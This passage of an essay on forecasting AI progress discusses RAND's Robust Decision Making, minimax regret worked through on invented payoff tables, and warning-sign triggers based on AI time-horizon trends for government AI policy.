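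He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. AI would reach about 56 if it improved on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and 65 if it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety says it improved on ordinary superforecasters. He admits that this is not a convincing way to find the limit. There is no particular reason to expect AI's advantage to match either of those.

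Nobody can observe q for a one-time event, so the only way to show that an error was avoidable is for someone to do better with the same information. Most errors in forecasts of AI benchmarks seem to have been avoidable, since nearly all were in the same direction and people who extended the recent trend did better. Some of the remaining error comes from secrecy, because employees of AI companies know about models that the public has not seen. Better access to that information would reduce this error even where better reasoning might not help.

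Forecasts of which conjecture AI will prove next may be closer to Reeves's view. Each conjecture either has a proof within reach or doesn't, so the uncertainty may not come from randomness in the world. But finding out could take almost as much work as finding the proof. If it does, a forecaster who hasn't done that work is in much the same position as someone predicting the weather.

### Robust Decision Making

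Even an accurate probability may not tell a planner what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of some event says little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Researchers at RAND developed *Robust Decision Making* for situations of deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues describe it as running the usual analysis backwards, so that it starts with a plan instead of a prediction:

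1. The people involved agree on their goals, list what they are uncertain about, and choose a candidate policy.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how the policy would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, compare the new version with the old one, and repeat the process until the people involved are willing to accept the result.

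In 2007 RAND used the method to help a Southern California water agency. The agency's 25-year plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of them.

They then found that a combination of three conditions explained most of the failures. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into the ground had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imported water by more than expected. The plan generally did well unless all three occurred together. The agency could therefore watch for these conditions without anyone having to estimate how likely they were.

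Building everything at once would have removed almost all the risk, but it would have been hard to do. RAND also tested a version of the plan with the same first steps, in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and do more if it grew too large. That change alone cut failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which cut failures to 25.

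### Choosing by regret

Planners can compare policies by their *regret*, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done. Under the *minimax regret* rule, planners choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

Suppose that a government is deciding when to build a costly system for testing and securing advanced AI. It can wait, act now, or start with a small team and build the rest when AI reaches some specified level. The table gives an invented payoff for each choice, with the regret in brackets:

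| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | −10 (16) | 16 |
| Act now | 4 (6) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 6 |
| Staged action | 8 (2) | 5 (1) | 3 (3) | 3 |

Waiting is best if progress is slow, because the government saves its money, but disastrous if progress is fast. Acting now is best in the other two futures. Staged action is never the best, but it is never more than 3 points worse than the best option. It is therefore the choice under minimax regret, the rule of picking the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best.

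The usual alternative is to multiply each payoff by the probability of that future and choose the policy with the highest total, its *expected value*. The answer then depends on the probabilities:

| Chance of slow, steady and fast progress | Wait | Act now | Staged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| One third each | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | −1.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

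Staged action has a higher expected value than acting now in the top row, a lower one in the bottom row, and the same one when all three futures are equally likely. Informed people's views on the speed of AI progress differ by at least as much as these rows do, so they could accept every payoff in the table and still argue indefinitely about which policy is better.

### Plans with warning signs

The value of staged action depends on how early its trigger gives warning. If the warning came late, the government would have less time to build, and the payoff under fast progress would be lower than 3. If that payoff fell below 0, the largest regret from staged action would exceed 6, and minimax regret would favour acting now.

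A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose the government needs a year to build its system and wants it ready before AI can do month-long tasks, about 160 hours of work. If time horizons double every seven months, the government can wait to start until they reach about 49 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it has to start at 16 hours, roughly what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. A government that does not know which trend will hold has to use the lower figure and accept that it may start much too early.

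It also needs a measure that will still work when needed. METR was running out of hard tasks when time horizons reached about 16 hours, the point at which this government would need an accurate reading. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration handles slow measurements differently, by counting what the company expects as well as what it has observed.

Sarma and colleagues suggest some AI milestones as triggers for reconsidering policies that assume slow progress. One is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger may already have been met, depending on what counts as a project. AI agents had written a precisely specified compiler by early 2026, but in October OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most of their longer research tasks. Sempere's complaint about vague questions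 applies to triggers too. If a government doesn't settle the details beforehand, people who dislike the planned response can argue that the trigger hasn't been met.

### RAND's advice on AI

RAND has recently applied much of this thinking to AI. In 2025, Lempert recommended that experts use several models instead of one, expect to learn as they go, and develop robust policies with the people they affect.

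Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as military planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, even if they don't agree on its probability. The review separates policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and learning to evaluate AI systems, from those that depend on the timing. For example, strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if progress is fast, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is slow.

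It also matches different policies to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and wages, provided the government has already set up the programmes, which can take years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

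The review rates the signals that planners might use by how robust they are. It rates trends in compute and investment as high, the continuation of scaling laws as moderate, and predictions of particular dates or economic effects as low. This roughly matches the record, in which forecasts of rates have done better than forecasts of particular events.

Planners disagree about how much to spend on preparing for fast progress. One side argues that preparing too late could be catastrophic, while preparing too early wastes only some money on expertise that would be useful anyway. The other side replies that early rules can also do serious harm, by favouring large companies over small ones and discouraging research without anyone noticing the loss. It adds that the threat of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are worthwhile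 in either case. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether to fund expensive measures that would help only if progress is fast.

They also warn that watching and adjusting may be too slow. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is clear, and yearly reviews would be too infrequent. The warning is serious for anyone who relies on staged action, and it looks stronger since METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

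In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to competition between countries. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each country may believe that the first to get there will have a lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. A strategy can be robust only relative to a goal, and the goal here is American security. Someone more worried about losing control of AI might want to test a slowdown as well.

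These reports offer principles and frameworks, but they don't test AI policies against hundreds of simulated futures, as RAND did with the water plan. Such testing would be harder for AI, because analysts understand how rainfall affects a reservoir much better than they understand how a licensing law affects the way AI companies behave. Robust Decision Making can work without accurate predictions, but its model must cover the important ways a policy could fail.

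### Do the probabilities come back in?

A critic can object that planners who claim to do without probabilities hide them in their choice of futures and payoffs. For example, someone could add a fourth future to the government's table, in which progress is so fast that the trigger comes too late. The payoffs in that future are −20 for waiting, 5 for acting now and −8 for staged action. The largest regret from staged action then rises from 3 to 13, and acting now becomes the best choice under minimax regret. A planner who leaves that future out presumably judges its probability too low to matter, but including it gives it as much influence as any other future, however unlikely it is.

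The choice also depends on the decision rule. A planner who wanted the best worst case would act now even in the original table, because the lowest payoff from acting now is 4, compared with 3 for staged action and −10 for waiting.

Defenders of the method can reply that it uses probabilities at the end, once it is clear which ones matter. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another. In the original table, waiting can have the highest expected value only if the chance of fast progress is below about 13%. Two people who put that chance at 20% and 60% can therefore agree not to wait. The choice between acting now and staged action is closer. If the chance of fast progress is 20%, acting now is better only when the chance of slow progress is below 28%.

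Ordinary forecasts can contain hidden assumptions too. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, which many people found unrealistic. Before Congress renewed the guarantee, RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions.

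The reply works well for disagreements about futures that people have already listed, but less well for futures that nobody has imagined. Sempere warns that scenario planning might be even worse than forecasting here, since planners can assume more strongly that they know the shape of the future and can have no way to notice when all their scenarios are wrong. They can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what each scenario implies for a few measurable quantities. If the results match none of the scenarios, planners know they need new ones, though they may find out too late for this to help much.
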